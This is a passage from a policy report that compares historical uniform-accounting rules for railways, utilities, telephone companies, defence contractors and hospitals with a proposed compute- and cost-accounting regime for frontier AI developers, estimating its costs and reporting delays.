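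allowed revenue = operating expenses + depreciation + taxes + (rate of return × value of property)

Under this rule, how a railway classifies a cost affects what its customers pay. Suppose a railway spends $1 million on a bridge that will last 50 years, and the fair return is 6% (invented figures). If the railway records the bridge as an operating expense, its allowed revenue rises by $1 million that year. If it records the bridge as an investment, its allowed revenue rises by only $80,000 in the first year ($20,000 in depreciation and $60,000 in return), and customers keep paying for the bridge for decades. A railway that wanted a rate increase could make its profits look low by recording improvements as repairs.

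Hooper (1916), in *The Accounting System Prescribed for Railroads By the Interstate Commerce Commission*, traces the ICC's categories to accounts that one railway had introduced in the 1860s. The ICC's instructions, reproduced in the early handbook *Valuation, depreciation and the rate base*, required companies to record what they had actually paid. A railway that shared the cost of a track with another could record only its own part.

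The railways fought the rules, especially a June 1907 order to record depreciation on locomotives and wagons. The dispute led to name-calling, refusals to comply and lawsuits. In *Kansas City Southern Railway Company v. United States of America* (1913), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the ICC's rules for recording improvements, more than four years after they took effect.

Some evidence suggests that the rules changed behaviour. In *Enforceable Accounting Rules and Income Measurement by Early 20th Century Railroads*, Sivakumar and Waymire (2003) tested whether the rules led to more cautious profit figures and less smoothing of profits from year to year. The effects were stronger for companies whose rates the ICC regulated more intensely. They infer that managers respond to accounting rules partly because of the other regulation attached to those rules.

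The ICC had less success when it used the accounts for wider aims. In the 1920s it used railways' rates of return to discourage speculation in their shares, encourage mergers and supervise their finances, as *From Rate Regulation to Financial Control* describes. The ICC gave up this approach when it proved ineffective in the Depression. A 1920 law, for example, made railways hand over half of any earnings above 6% of the value of their property. The accounts showed the railways' earnings, but the ICC and the companies disagreed about what the property was worth. In 1929 the Supreme Court rejected the ICC's method of valuation, and in 1933 Congress repealed the law. Miranti (1989) argues in *The Mind's Eye of Reform* that the ICC often missed its goals because it struggled to produce accurate and relevant statistics.

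Dividing the cost of shared track between passenger and freight trains also caused disputes. By the ICC's formula, passenger trains lost more than $700 million in 1957. Critics replied that railways would save much less by ending passenger services, because they would still need most of the track for freight.

A poor accounting method could also survive for decades. Railways left the original cost of their track on the books without depreciating it, recorded replacements as expenses and added only the cost of improvements. Casey's *Why Retirement-Replacement-Betterment Accounting Should Continue to be Applied to Railroad Track Structure* defended this as one accepted form of depreciation. Critics said the method stopped railways from recovering their original investment and left them short of money to replace ageing track. The ICC ordered depreciation for track in 1926 and again in 1931,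 but neither order took effect. In 1968 Jones's *Railroad Financial Reporting and Auditor Responsibility* found that the ICC and the railways he questioned were essentially satisfied with the system. In 1983 the ICC announced that it would require track depreciation.

The system was also less uniform than its name suggests. Jones found that the ICC allowed different treatments of large items if a company justified them. From 1962 railways could use ordinary accounting principles in reports to shareholders if they explained the differences from their ICC accounts. Some did, some kept to the ICC's rules and others mixed the two. One large railway switched back to the ICC's rules in 1966 because of the effect on its reported profit.

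*Sunsetting the ICC* recounts how the railways had lost much of their monopoly to lorries by 1980, when Congress freed most railway rates. Congress abolished the ICC in 1995, but its successor still requires the largest railways to keep uniform accounts, partly because it hears complaints from customers who can use only one railway.

### Electricity

In the 1920s, holding companies controlled many of America's electric utilities and sold assets between their own subsidiaries at inflated prices. The buyer could then ask customers to pay a return on the inflated price. From 1937, the Federal Power Commission's uniform accounts required a utility to record an asset's original cost, meaning its cost to the company that first used it for public service. In 1944 the Supreme Court upheld an order that made Northwestern Electric write off $3.5 million it had added to its assets for stock issued decades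 earlier. This is probably the clearest success of uniform accounts, because the regulator identified and removed a specific kind of inflated cost.

The commission's successor is the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC). Its accounts separate the cost of generating electricity from the cost of transmitting it over long distances and distributing it to customers. They also have categories for customer service and general overheads. FERC's *Accounting Matters* describes the accounts as the foundation of its accounting programme, which supports rates based on the cost of service. Many transmission rates use a formula that takes its figures from a utility's annual report, so a cost recorded in the wrong account can automatically raise customers' bills.

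Utilities assign a cost directly to one activity where they can. They often divide office overheads in proportion to wages, so if transmission workers earn 15% of the wages, transmission bears 15% of the overheads. Groups of utilities also share companies that provide legal, computing and other services. In 2006 FERC added a separate set of uniform accounts for these service companies.

The accounts did not stop improper charges. In February 2022 an audit by FERC's staff found that FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility group at the centre of a bribery scandal, had included lobbying costs in its transmission rates.

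FERC has also been slow to update the categories. In April 1996 it ordered utilities to open their transmission lines to competitors and provide transmission separately from generation, but it did not finish revising its accounts to accommodate the restructuring until December 2005. Wind and solar farms had no accounts of their own until FERC's *Accounting and Reporting Treatment of Certain Renewable Energy Assets* (2023), which also created new accounts for computer hardware and software. Before that, a utility recorded a wind farm in the same group of accounts as a gas turbine, so an official could not tell from the group's total how much the utility had spent on wind.

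### Telephones

The Communications Act of 1934 lets the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) prescribe telephone companies' accounts. The FCC's current system, Part 32, records the cost of switches, cables and other equipment, along with the cost of maintaining the network, serving customers and running the company. According to its opening rule, the accounts are designed to reflect "stable, recurring financial data".

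As the FCC explains, a telephone company first records its costs in the uniform accounts. It then separates the costs of regulated services from those of unregulated ones, so that telephone customers don't pay for its other businesses. Next it divides the regulated costs between calls within a state, which state officials regulate, and calls between states, which the FCC regulates. It divides some of these costs by measured use. But the line to a customer's home carries both kinds of call, and the FCC assigns 25% of its cost to interstate service, however the customer uses it.

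In 2001 the FCC froze many of these percentages for five years while it worked on a better method. It has extended the freeze repeatedly, most recently in November 2024 for up to six years, according to Communications Daily's *Carrier Groups* (2025). Companies may therefore still be using dial-up-era percentages in 2030. A fixed percentage is cheap for companies to apply and prevents arguments, but after so long it is a poor guide to how customers use the network.

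### One pole, two costs

Telephone and electricity companies rent space on their poles to other companies, and the FCC uses the owner's uniform accounts to limit the rent. American law has had two rules for dividing the cost of a pole.

The FCC assumes a typical pole is 37.5 feet long. The bottom 24 feet are unusable because they are underground or too close to the ground, which leaves 13.5 feet for equipment. A cable takes up one foot. Suppose the pole costs its owner $100 a year (an invented figure), including maintenance, depreciation, tax and a return on the investment.

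Under a 1978 law, a cable television company pays in proportion to its share of the usable space:

$100 × 1 ÷ 13.5 = $7.41

A 1996 law created a different rule for telecommunications companies. Each pays for the foot it uses and for an equal share of two-thirds of the unusable space. If three companies use the pole, the cost is:

$100 × (1 + ⅔ × 24 ÷ 3) ÷ 37.5 = $16.89

If five companies use it, the cost is $11.20. The second rule can therefore more than double the cost of the same foot of pole, although both calculations start from identical accounts.

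Both rules are reasonable. A company that uses more of the pole arguably benefits more from its height, which supports dividing the whole cost by share of usable space. But every user needs its cable well above the ground, however little space the cable takes up, which supports dividing most of the cost of the unusable space equally.

In 2011 the FCC decided that the gap was discouraging companies from extending their networks. It kept the second rule's division of space but applied it to only 44% of the pole's cost in rural areas and 66% in cities. The rent fell to $7.43 for a rural pole with three users and to $7.39 for a city pole with five. The FCC had chosen roughly the price it wanted and then adjusted the costs to match. A regulator would face a similar choice over who pays for the idle chips in an AI cluster.

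### From cost-based prices to price caps

If a regulator bases prices on costs, a company has little reason to cut its costs, as the earlier theory of cost observation explains. In 1991 the FCC moved the largest local telephone companies to price caps. In simplified form:

maximum price increase = inflation − X

X is the productivity gain that the regulator expects. The FCC first set it at 3.3%, so with inflation of 4% a company could raise prices by 0.7%. A company that cut its costs faster than expected could keep all its profits up to a return of 12.25%. It had to give customers half of any profit above that, and all of it above 16.25%. The FCC still needed accounts to measure these returns. When it dropped profit sharing in 1997, it removed one of the strongest reasons for keeping the accounts.

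The companies asked to stop keeping Part 32 accounts altogether. The FCC refused at first but opened a review in 2014. In *Comprehensive Review of the Part 32 Uniform System of Accounts* (2017), it let companies under price caps use ordinary accounting principles instead. They would no longer need two sets of books, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FCC Approves ILEC Shift to GAAP Accounting, Mitigates Pole Rate Impact* (2017).

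Commissioner Michael O'Rielly asked the FCC's staff about the old accounting requirements in 2014 and concluded that the staff would rarely, "if ever", use the data, according to Inside Towers' *New Accounting Rules From FCC Cure ‘Pole Attachment Rate Shock’*. He thought most possible uses, except for pole rents, were speculative. Another commissioner, Mignon Clyburn, voted for the change but worried that the FCC was acting too soon.

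Dropping uniform accounts can affect prices that other companies pay. When the FCC allowed ordinary accounts instead, rents for space on poles could have risen suddenly, because ordinary accounts can value the same poles differently. The FCC therefore included a transition of up to 12 years to protect the companies renting the space.

Price caps have a mixed record. In a 2002 study of American states, Chunrong Ai and David Sappington found that telephone companies modernised their networks more under price caps and similar schemes than under cost-based regulation, but that profits and total investment differed little. Price caps don't always remove the need for accounts. Britain pioneered them with British Telecom in 1984, and the company's regulator still requires it to publish regulatory accounts, which help the regulator set new caps.

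Many small rural telephone companies in the United States still have cost-based rates, and some of them defend the accounting rules. In 2025 their trade association, NTCA, told the FCC that it would be "premature" to declare all the rules for dividing costs unnecessary. Rural companies have reason to be cautious, because the division affects how they recover their costs. The need for these rules may shrink further, since the FCC's *Price Cap Business Data Services* (2025) proposes to end rate regulation for certain business lines, and in February 2026 the FCC proposed to stop setting some charges to telephone customers in advance.

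### Defence contractors

The US government buys many weapons without competitive bidding, often because only one company can make them. It then negotiates a price based on the supplier's costs. GAO's *Feasibility of Applying Uniform Cost-Accounting Standards To Negotiated Defense Contracts* (1970), a report by Congress's audit office, found that negotiated contracts made up about $33 billion of the Defense Department's $38 billion in annual procurement spending. Each supplier chose its own way to count costs.

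Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the navy's nuclear propulsion programme, campaigned for common cost accounting standards. According to the GAO, he told Congress that industry would not write them because "it is not to their advantage to do so". In 1970 Congress created the Cost Accounting Standards Board, which had issued 19 standards by 1980.

The standards set rules for how a company measures certain costs and divides them among its contracts, but they don't impose a single list of accounts. The largest suppliers must also describe their methods in a disclosure statement, use them consistently and tell the government about any changes. If a change would raise the cost of existing contracts, the government can refuse to pay the increase.

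A contractor charges direct costs, such as an engineer's time on one aircraft, to that aircraft's contract. It groups indirect costs into pools and splits each pool using a measure of what caused the costs or what benefited from them. For head-office costs that have no obvious measure, one standard sets each division's portion as the average of its shares of payroll, revenue and physical assets. A division with 10% of the payroll, 20% of the revenue and 30% of the assets (invented figures) would bear 20% of these costs.

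The standard on depreciation solved a problem with how contractors charged for equipment. According to the Cost Accounting Standards Board's *Conformance of Cost Accounting Standards to Generally Accepted Accounting Principles* (2025), many contractors in 1975 were using tax rules to write off equipment faster than it wore out. This moved costs into the early years of a machine's life, so contracts in those years were charged too much. Generally accepted accounting principles have since ruled out the practice, and the Board decided that it no longer needed most of the standard.

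The Cost Accounting Standards Board kept a rule that stops the government from paying twice for the same asset after a merger. In an invented example, a contractor buys a machine for $10 million and charges $6 million of depreciation to government contracts. Another company then acquires the contractor and values the machine at $8 million. Without the rule, the two companies could charge the government a total of $14 million for a $10 million machine. Industry associations wanted the Board to drop this rule as well, and the Board admitted that it did not know how much money was at stake.

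The system's weakest period began in September 1980, when the Board shut down. GAO's *Cost Accounting Standards* (1984) reports that the Board closed because it had received no funding for the following year. The standards stayed in force, but nobody could revise them or grant exemptions. In testimony in May 1984, the GAO warned that conditions kept changing while the standards did not. Congress revived the Board in 1988.

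Many companies also limit their government work to avoid the standards, according to Inside Government Contracts' *FY26 NDAA Aims to Raise the Dollar Thresholds* (2025). Defending the standards, Danielle Brian of the watchdog group POGO argued instead, in *Testimony of POGO's Danielle Brian to the Cost Accounting Standards (CAS) Board*, that the important question was how much the government bought on the basis of cost, which was then about 70% of contract spending.

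The government has recently sided largely with the suppliers. In July 2026 the Cost Accounting Standards Board removed 68 of the 72 requirements in four standards (Smith 2026, *CAS Board Finalizes Rule Aligning 4 Cost Accounting Standards With GAAP*). In September it abolished a fifth standard. One commenter on the plans objected that disputes would become more complicated without specific standards to apply. The Board replied that contractors would still have to follow the methods they had disclosed.

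Another rule, the Cost Accounting Standards Board's *Increase of Monetary Thresholds and Other Matters Related to Cost Accounting Standards* (2026), raised the threshold for full coverage from $50 million in contracts to $100 million. Using five years of data, the Board estimated that this would reduce the number of fully covered entities from 773 to 564, but the value of their contracts only from $1.22 trillion to $1.21 trillion. When a few large companies do most of the spending, a regulator can exempt many smaller ones and lose little information.

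### Hospitals

Medicare, the American health programme for older people, began in 1966 by paying hospitals the reasonable cost of treating its patients. Hospitals still file yearly cost reports. They first divide the costs of support departments among the departments that treat patients, using measures such as floor area for building costs and weight of washing for laundry costs. They then work out Medicare's share of the costs.

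In 1983 Medicare began to pay a fixed price for each type of hospital stay but still paid for most outpatient care according to cost. Hospitals could therefore earn more by moving overheads from inpatients to outpatients in their accounts. Leslie Eldenburg and Sanjay Kallapur (1997) studied hospitals in Washington State and found evidence that they had done this and had also treated a larger share of patients as outpatients. Reallocating overheads raised Medicare's bill without changing what the hospitals spent.

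A safety quota would give AI developers a similar reason to classify shared costs as safety spending. Officials still use Medicare's cost reports to update the fixed prices and to check whether hospitals are losing money on Medicare patients.

### How closely do AI developers resemble these industries?

Frontier developers share the conditions that make cost information valuable to a regulator. They lack several of the conditions that made older systems workable.

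| Condition | Railways, electricity and telephones | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Stable product | Mostly | No, with new models every few months |
| Long-lived assets | Often decades | About four to six years for chips |
| Local monopoly | Usually | No |
| A price for the regulator to set | Yes | No |
| A few large companies | Yes | Yes |
| Shared assets | Track, poles, lines | Clusters, data, research staff |
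| Company knows more than the regulator | Yes | Yes |

The lack of a price matters most, because prices gave officials a reason to use the accounts every year and customers a reason to challenge them. A cable company, for example, has reason to check a pole owner's figures because an error costs it money. Nobody outside an AI company would lose money as directly if the company misclassified some research. The history of telephone accounts suggests that companies will ask to drop such records if officials can't point to a decision that uses them. A fee or a limit on research compute could provide such a decision, but the government would need to choose it before designing the accounts.

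AI developers would also have different reasons to misreport than utilities do. A utility usually gains by overstating its costs, so its regulator looks for expenses that don't belong in the accounts. An AI developer near a compute threshold gains by understating its total compute, so its regulator has to look for omitted work, which is harder to find in a list of what the company chose to report.

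Fixed categories are risky because AI changes quickly. FERC took almost ten years to adapt its accounts to a reform it had ordered. AI categories written ten years ago, in 2016, would have predated the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and would have had no separate place for much of what developers now spend on post-training. Detailed records of chip-hours, dates and jobs would let a regulator reclassify the work when the categories change.

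Estimates of equipment life matter more when the equipment is short-lived. Adding two years to the estimate cuts yearly depreciation by about 5% for a power line expected to last 40 years, but by a third for a chip expected to last four, as in the earlier training-run example. A long legal dispute would also do more damage. The railway case that ended in 1913 took about four years, which is a chip's whole working life under the shorter estimate.

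Competition makes it harder to publish AI developers' accounts than utilities' accounts. American utilities' annual reports to FERC are public, and a local monopoly has few direct rivals. Frontier developers compete closely, and a detailed breakdown of research spending could reveal their plans. If the regulator kept the accounts secret, it would lose the help of customers, researchers and rivals who might spot mistakes.

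Defence contracting is the closest match to AI development. It has a few large suppliers, changing products and shared research, and the government often lacks a competitive price to compare with the suppliers' costs. Its accounting rules exempt commercial products and services, so they wouldn't automatically cover AI developers that sell to the government. But a regulator could borrow the disclosure statement those rules use. Each developer would file its method for dividing compute and costs, follow it consistently, and explain any change before making it. Recalculating old figures under the new method would show whether an increase in safety spending came from more work or from a different allocation rule.

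Such a system would let companies keep categories that suit their own work, and it would be easier to update than a full list of accounts. But two developers could disclose different methods, follow them, and still report totals that aren't comparable. An official could use their accounts to see how each company's spending changed over time, but would still need one counting rule to apply a compute threshold to both.

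## What would the system cost to build and maintain?

No government has proposed a full accounting system for AI developers, and no official estimate of its cost is known. The closest figure comes from the Commerce Department's lapsed 2024 proposal, which covered a much smaller task. In the hypothetical scenario later in this section, which is based on rules in other industries, a large developer might spend $4 million to $20 million to set up such a system and $2 million to $15 million a year to run it. At its rate of spending in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic would spend $15 million, the top of the yearly range, on compute in less than four hours.

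### One-time and yearly costs

| Cost | When | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the standard | Once | Regulator or standards body, with staff lent by companies |
| Tagging workloads | Mostly once | Developer |
| Changing the ledgers | Once | Developer |
| Secure filing | Once, plus upkeep | Developer and regulator |
| Accountants and engineers | Yearly | Developer |
| Outside audit | Yearly | Developer |
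| Adapting to new rules | At each revision | Developer and regulator |
| Regulator's analysts | Yearly | Taxpayers, or developers through a fee |

Tagging means labelling each job on a cluster, such as "model A, post-training", so that software can add up the chip-hours later. Changing the ledgers is accounting work and includes reconciling them with the published accounts.

Changes to accounting rules can create new one-time costs. For example, FERC's *Information Collection Request* for its small-utility form has a separate "one time" entry for updating accounts after the 2023 rule on wind and solar farms.

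### Commerce's 333 hours

In its Federal Register notice, the Commerce Department estimated that its AI survey would take the newly covered companies a total of 5,000 hours a year. The department expected to cover at most 15 companies, which would average 333 hours each, or about two months' work for one person. With five companies, the average would be 1,000 hours each. The notice gives no dollar figure for this time. At $103 an hour, the rate FERC uses for utilities, 333 hours would cost about $34,000. At $400 an hour, which is perhaps closer to the cost of an AI engineer, they would cost about $133,000.

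The survey would not have produced a set of accounts. The law firm WSGR's list of likely survey questions included none about development spending or how chip time is divided among projects.

Two trade associations thought the estimate was too low even for this. *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* (2024) argued that it "vastly underestimates" the work. SIIA (2024), which represents software and information companies, also called it too low, citing its members' experience. Neither gave its own figure, so it's hard to tell how large they thought the error was. Both asked for reports once or twice a year instead of every quarter.

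### How agencies make their estimates

The Paperwork Reduction Act requires a federal agency to estimate how many hours a new reporting form will take and get approval from the White House budget office before it can enforce the form. The table compares several such estimates. The utility figures come from FERC (2025), the hospital figures from CMS (the agency that runs Medicare), and the cost of checking financial controls from GAO's record of an SEC estimate.

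| Rule and year of estimate | Organisations reporting | Hours each, per year | Cost each, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce's AI survey, 2024 (never in force) | 0 to 15 | 333, if there are 15 | Not priced |
| Large electric utilities' yearly report, 2025 | 216 | 1,168 | $120,304 |
| Electric utilities' three quarterly reports, 2025 | 218 | 504 | $51,912 |
| Medicare hospital cost report, 2025 | 6,044 | 675 | $37,612 |
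| Managers' assessment of financial controls, 2003 | About 13,600 | 383 | $91,000 |

For utilities, filing three quarterly reports adds 43% to the hours spent on the yearly report. The quarterly reports take much less time than three more yearly reports would because they mostly repeat parts of the yearly one. The added work might be similar for AI developers if they filed a few compute totals each quarter and the full accounts once a year.

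The hospital estimate shows how agencies do the calculation. CMS assumes that clerks spend 538 hours keeping records and accountants spend 137 hours preparing the report. It doubles their average wages to cover benefits and overheads:

538 × $47.68 + 137 × $87.30 = $37,611.94

Multiplying this by 6,044 hospitals gives $227 million a year. In 2010 CMS priced almost the same number of hours at $15 each and got $62 million. A few years later it used $40 an hour and got $166 million. The estimate nearly quadrupled between 2010 and 2025, although the time per hospital rose only from 673 hours to 675.

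CMS also counts only the records that a hospital wouldn't otherwise keep, and it assumes no capital costs. An estimate for AI developers made the same way would leave out the cluster logs they already have, and perhaps the software to turn those logs into accounts.

A company's reporting hours can differ from the industry average without either figure being wrong. FERC's average for a quarterly report is 168 hours. FirstEnergy reported nearly 70 hours, while Southern California Edison reported about 900 hours for three filings, or 300 each. Entergy's 1,050 hours a year cover reports for several subsidiaries, which its staff prepare separately. FERC calculates cost by multiplying hours by wages, which leaves out what utilities pay for software to make the reports machine-readable. FERC replied that its figure was meant to be an industry average.

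There are fewer comparable figures for AI laws. The Paperwork Reduction Act doesn't apply to states, so California, New York and Illinois didn't have to publish such an estimate. New York agencies must describe expected costs when they propose rules, so the state's new AI office would probably have to do the same if it asks for compute figures. In 2021 the European Commission estimated that complying with the AI Act would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. Lawmakers added the rules on general-purpose models after that, so the estimate is little help in working out what compute records would cost.

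### The $91,000 estimate

The best-known failure of this method concerns section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Section 404 requires managers of public companies to assess their controls over financial reporting, the procedures that prevent and catch errors in the accounts. At larger companies, an outside auditor must also check those controls.

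In 2003, the SEC estimated that complying with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act (SOx) would cost $91,000 per company. In a survey of 217 public companies reported by eWeek, the first year cost an average of $4.36 million, about 48 times as much. The companies had also underestimated the cost. In January 2004 they expected it to be $1.94 million, and that July they expected $3.14 million, according to Euromoney's *Survey finds SOx compliance costs exceed estimates*.

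Lee's *About That $91,000* explains that the two amounts measure different things. The SEC counted only the hours that managers would spend on their assessment and the related paperwork. It left out auditors' fees, software and travel. It also left out the cost of maintaining good controls, because a 1977 law already required companies to have them. Auditors' fees averaged $1.30 million in the survey, but even without them the cost was about 34 times the SEC's figure. The SEC's acting chief accountant at the time later admitted in Compliance Week that its estimates had been bad.

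An AI regulator could repeat this mistake by estimating the time needed to file a compute total but not the cost of making the total reliable. AI developers have had financial controls for years, but no American law has required similar controls over their cluster logs.

Complying with Section 404 also became cheaper as companies gained experience and the rules became simpler. An SEC (2009) staff study found that the average cost for companies subject to both requirements fell from $2.87 million to $2.33 million after reforms in 2007. The median was much lower, falling from $1.19 million to $1.04 million, which suggests that a few companies with very high costs raised the average.

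GAO's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025) measured part of the audit cost by following a sample of companies as they lost their exemption from the outside check of controls. Their audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13%, in the year they lost it. The sample was not representative, and the increase doesn't include staff time.

Anthropic will have to comply with section 404 in any case, normally from its second annual report as a public company. An auditor of its AI accounts could reuse much of the work done on invoices and payroll for section 404, but would need new tests for chip-hours.

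### Staffing the regulator

The Commission says the EU's AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, including lawyers, economists and technical specialists. The office also promotes AI research and innovation, so only some of its staff supervise frontier developers. The NIST centre that works on frontier models has the $10 million budget mentioned earlier. Neither body was set up to maintain an industry's accounts.

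Medicare gives a better idea of what routine processing costs. CMS estimates that the government spends $65 million a year on hospital cost reports, nearly all of it on contractors that process and audit them. This comes to about $10,700 per hospital, or 29 cents for every dollar the hospitals spend on the reports. An AI regulator would probably spend far more per company, because it would spread the cost of its systems and specialists over few companies.

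Auditing becomes much more expensive when a government pays companies according to their costs. The US Defense Contract Audit Agency, which examines military suppliers' costs, had roughly 4,000 staff in the early 2020s. An AI regulator could manage with a small fraction of that number because it would have no contract payments to settle.

### A scenario for ten developers

The quantities below are invented. An accountant costs $200,000 a year, which is close to 2,000 hours of work at FERC's hourly rate, and an engineer costs $800,000. In the low scenario, developers already tag most jobs by project and the rules rarely change. In the high scenario, developers have to rebuild their tagging systems, record the purpose of each job and revise their records every year.

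| For each developer | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Set-up: engineers | 4 person-years, $3.2 million | 20 person-years, $16 million |
| Set-up: accountants | 2 person-years, $0.4 million | 10 person-years, $2 million |
| Set-up: software and secure filing | $0.4 million | $2 million |
| Total one-time cost | $4 million | $20 million |
| Yearly: engineers | 1 person, $0.8 million | 5 people, $4 million |
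| Yearly: accountants | 3 people, $0.6 million | 15 people, $3 million |
| Yearly: outside audit | $0.2 million | $3 million |
| Yearly: adapting to new rules | 10% of set-up cost, $0.4 million | 25% of set-up cost, $5 million |
| Total yearly cost | $2 million | $15 million |

The low audit cost is close to the median increase GAO found. The high cost matches one company's total audit fee in 2024, which a member of its audit committee described to GAO.

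| For the regulator and all ten developers | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator, one-time: standard | $3 million | $20 million |
| Regulator, one-time: filing system | $2 million | $10 million |
| Regulator, yearly: analysts at $200,000 each | 10 people, $2 million | 60 people, $12 million |
| Regulator, yearly: security and outside experts | $1 million | $8 million |
| Everyone's one-time cost | $45 million | $230 million |
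| Everyone's yearly cost | $23 million | $170 million |

Over five years, the total would be $160 million in the low scenario and $1.08 billion in the high one. Official ranges can be just as wide. Lee cites a 2014 SEC rule on stock exchanges' computer systems, which the agency estimated would initially cost the organisations covered a total of $14 million to $106 million, not counting paperwork.

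Even the high scenario could be too low. A 1994 study for the Defense Department by the consultancies Coopers & Lybrand and TASC put the cost of complying with the Cost Accounting Standards at about 0.7% of contractors' costs, excluding purchased materials. Anthropic's operating expenses other than compute were $15.7 billion in the first nine months of 2026, and 0.7% of that is $110 million. The comparison is rough, because defence suppliers divide costs among hundreds of contracts and much of Anthropic's spending would need little extra accounting. But it shows how expensive a system could become if every cost had to follow the government's rules.

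The amounts are still small beside a leading developer's compute bill. A yearly cost of $15 million would be less than 0.1% of what Anthropic spent on compute in those nine months. Cost is therefore a weak objection to requiring the accounts from the largest developers. Diverting staff from other work could matter more, especially if the best people to tag workloads are the engineers who keep the clusters running.

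### What could raise or lower the cost

CSET observes that many large companies already log compute by project. Developers could keep their own systems and convert the results into common categories, which would cost less than replacing the systems. CCIA and SIIA both asked the Commerce Department for consistent counting and recommended the Frontier Model Forum's method. A common method would also spare developers from paying lawyers and engineers to interpret a vague rule.

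The saving would be smaller if the regulator wanted information that the existing logs don't contain. A scheduler can record which team ran a job and for how long, but somebody may have to decide whether the job was safety research. If 2,000 researchers each spent five minutes a day labelling their jobs, 230 days a year, the work would take about 38,000 hours a year. At $400 an hour, that would cost $15.3 million, more than everything else in the high scenario's yearly budget for one developer. A rule could reduce this cost by letting researchers label a whole project once and having auditors check a sample of its jobs.

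Keeping the data confidential adds costs for both sides. The Commerce Department planned to collect notifications by email. SIIA objected that a hacker who got into an inbox could find both an encrypted attachment and the password sent separately, and it wanted an isolated system with strict access controls. SIIA and CCIA both asked the department to collect only essential information, and CCIA also wanted an explicit exemption from public-records requests. A detailed ledger would need stronger protection than the survey. Collecting summaries and inspecting the job logs at the developer's offices would reduce the risk of a leak, but inspectors would have to travel.

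Frequent rule changes could cost more than the original set-up. If each revision costs 25% of the set-up cost, four yearly revisions cost as much as building the system again. Small changes can be much cheaper. CMS estimated that adding two worksheets to the hospital cost report would take each hospital an extra hour on average, partly because the worksheets replaced separate forms. The hospital federation FAH (2021) objected to a larger revision, complaining that the proposed changes would add many fields with no apparent value to Medicare's payment policies and significantly increase the burden.

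Adding a field for a new chip would probably be cheap if the logs already recorded the chip type. A new definition of post-training might require engineers to relabel thousands of old jobs. The regulator could limit these costs by announcing changes once a year and applying them only to new work, but the new figures would be less comparable with earlier ones.

### Why small companies would pay more

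Some costs barely depend on a company's size. A developer has to learn the rules, build a reporting system and hire an auditor whether it runs 2,000 chips or 200,000. The table applies the scenario's yearly costs to three invented compute bills:

| Yearly compute bill | Accounts cost $2 million | Accounts cost $15 million |
|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | 0.01% | 0.075% |
| $1 billion | 0.2% | 1.5% |
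| $100 million | 2% | 15% |

A small developer would probably need fewer accountants than a large one, so the last figure is an upper estimate. But the SEC's staff did find that smaller companies paid more relative to their assets to comply with section 404, though larger ones paid more in dollars. Thomson Reuters' *House Panel Revisits Sarbanes-Oxley as Smaller Companies Cite Rising Burdens* reports that the chief executive of Arcutis, a company founded in 2016 to develop treatments for skin diseases, told Congress it has spent $11 million on the auditor requirement.

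Exempting small companies from the auditor requirement reduces their burden but may make their records less reliable. GAO examined 100 cases in which companies had to correct published accounts. Among the exempt companies, 73% reported both ineffective controls and serious weaknesses in them, compared with 59% of the others. GAO's sample wasn't representative, and the exempt companies were generally smaller, which could explain some of the difference.

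A cheaper alternative would be to require only a compute total from small developers and give them free software to calculate it. The regulator could ask for full accounts once a developer's compute or spending passed a higher threshold.

A size threshold would not protect a young company that spends heavily, such as an AI start-up with a billion-dollar compute bill and only a few accountants. In testimony to a House subcommittee, Allen (2025) presented evidence that the auditor requirement may reduce investment in innovation at young firms, and argued that such indirect costs can arise at firms of any size. American law lets some newly public companies postpone the auditor requirement for up to five years, but a frontier developer could train several generations of models in that time. It would make more sense to require compute totals from a young developer immediately and give it about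 a year to build the rest of its accounts.

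## How soon would the figures reach the regulator?

Even accurate accounts are of little use for some decisions if they arrive late. The reporting lag is the time between an activity and the regulator receiving a usable figure about it. Annual accounts can describe work a developer did 15 months earlier, while a notice of planned training can arrive before the work starts.

### Where the time goes

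Measurement, one of five parts of the lag, can take as little as a day because the scheduler records chip time while a job runs. In a cluster of 100,000 chips, some hardware fails about every 30 minutes, so Erben and colleagues suggest accepting cluster-wide averages instead of a log for each chip.

Closing the books takes longer because accountants wait for late invoices, estimate the bills that haven't arrived and divide the shared costs. An auditor then checks the result, and managers approve and file it. The regulator's analysts look for errors and compare the figures with those of other companies.

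| Days for each stage (all figures invented) | One compute total, unaudited | Full cost accounts, audited |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | 1 | 5 |
| Closing the books | 2 | 20 |
| Audit | 0 | 30 |
| Filing | 1 | 5 |
| Analysis | 3 | 30 |
| Total | 7 | 90 |

If the regulator asked for everything in one report, the compute total would arrive almost three months later than it needed to. Separate deadlines make more sense.

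### Deadlines and actual dates

| Report | Official deadline | Actual timing | Oldest activity covered, at the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| US public companies' annual accounts | 60 to 90 days after the year ends, depending on the company | Microsoft, year to June 2025: 30 days | 14 to 15 months old |
| US public companies' quarterly accounts | 40 or 45 days after the quarter ends | Microsoft, quarter to September 2025: 29 days | About 4½ months old |
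| EU notice of a model above 10²⁵ FLOP | Two weeks after the model crosses the threshold, or after the developer learns that it will | No known public dates | Can precede training |
| US proposal of 2024 | Every quarter | Never in force | Includes plans for the next six months |
| Large electric utilities' annual report to FERC | 18 April, 108 days after the year ends | Public after filing | About 15½ months old |
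| The same utilities' quarterly reports | 60 days after the quarter ends | Public after filing | About 5 months old |
| Medicare hospital cost report | Five months after the hospital's accounting year ends | Congress's Medicare advisers published 2023 margins in March 2025 | About 17 months old |

Microsoft filed audited annual accounts in half the time the law allowed, so an audit doesn't have to take months once a company's systems are well established. A new compute ledger would probably be slower in its first years. Newly public companies also get longer deadlines. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) lists the company as a "non-accelerated filer", which normally gives it 90 days, until 31 March 2027, to file its first annual report.

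The Medicare example includes time for analysis. Hospitals file within five months, but the advisers published the hospitals' 2023 margins about 15 months after the year ended.

### Anthropic's 118 days

When Anthropic made its filing public on 26 October 2026, the full results ended on 30 June, 118 days earlier. At fivefold yearly growth, a quantity rises in that time by a factor of:

5^(118 ÷ 365) ≈ 1.7

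The oldest work in the half-year totals dated from 1 January, 298 days before the filing.

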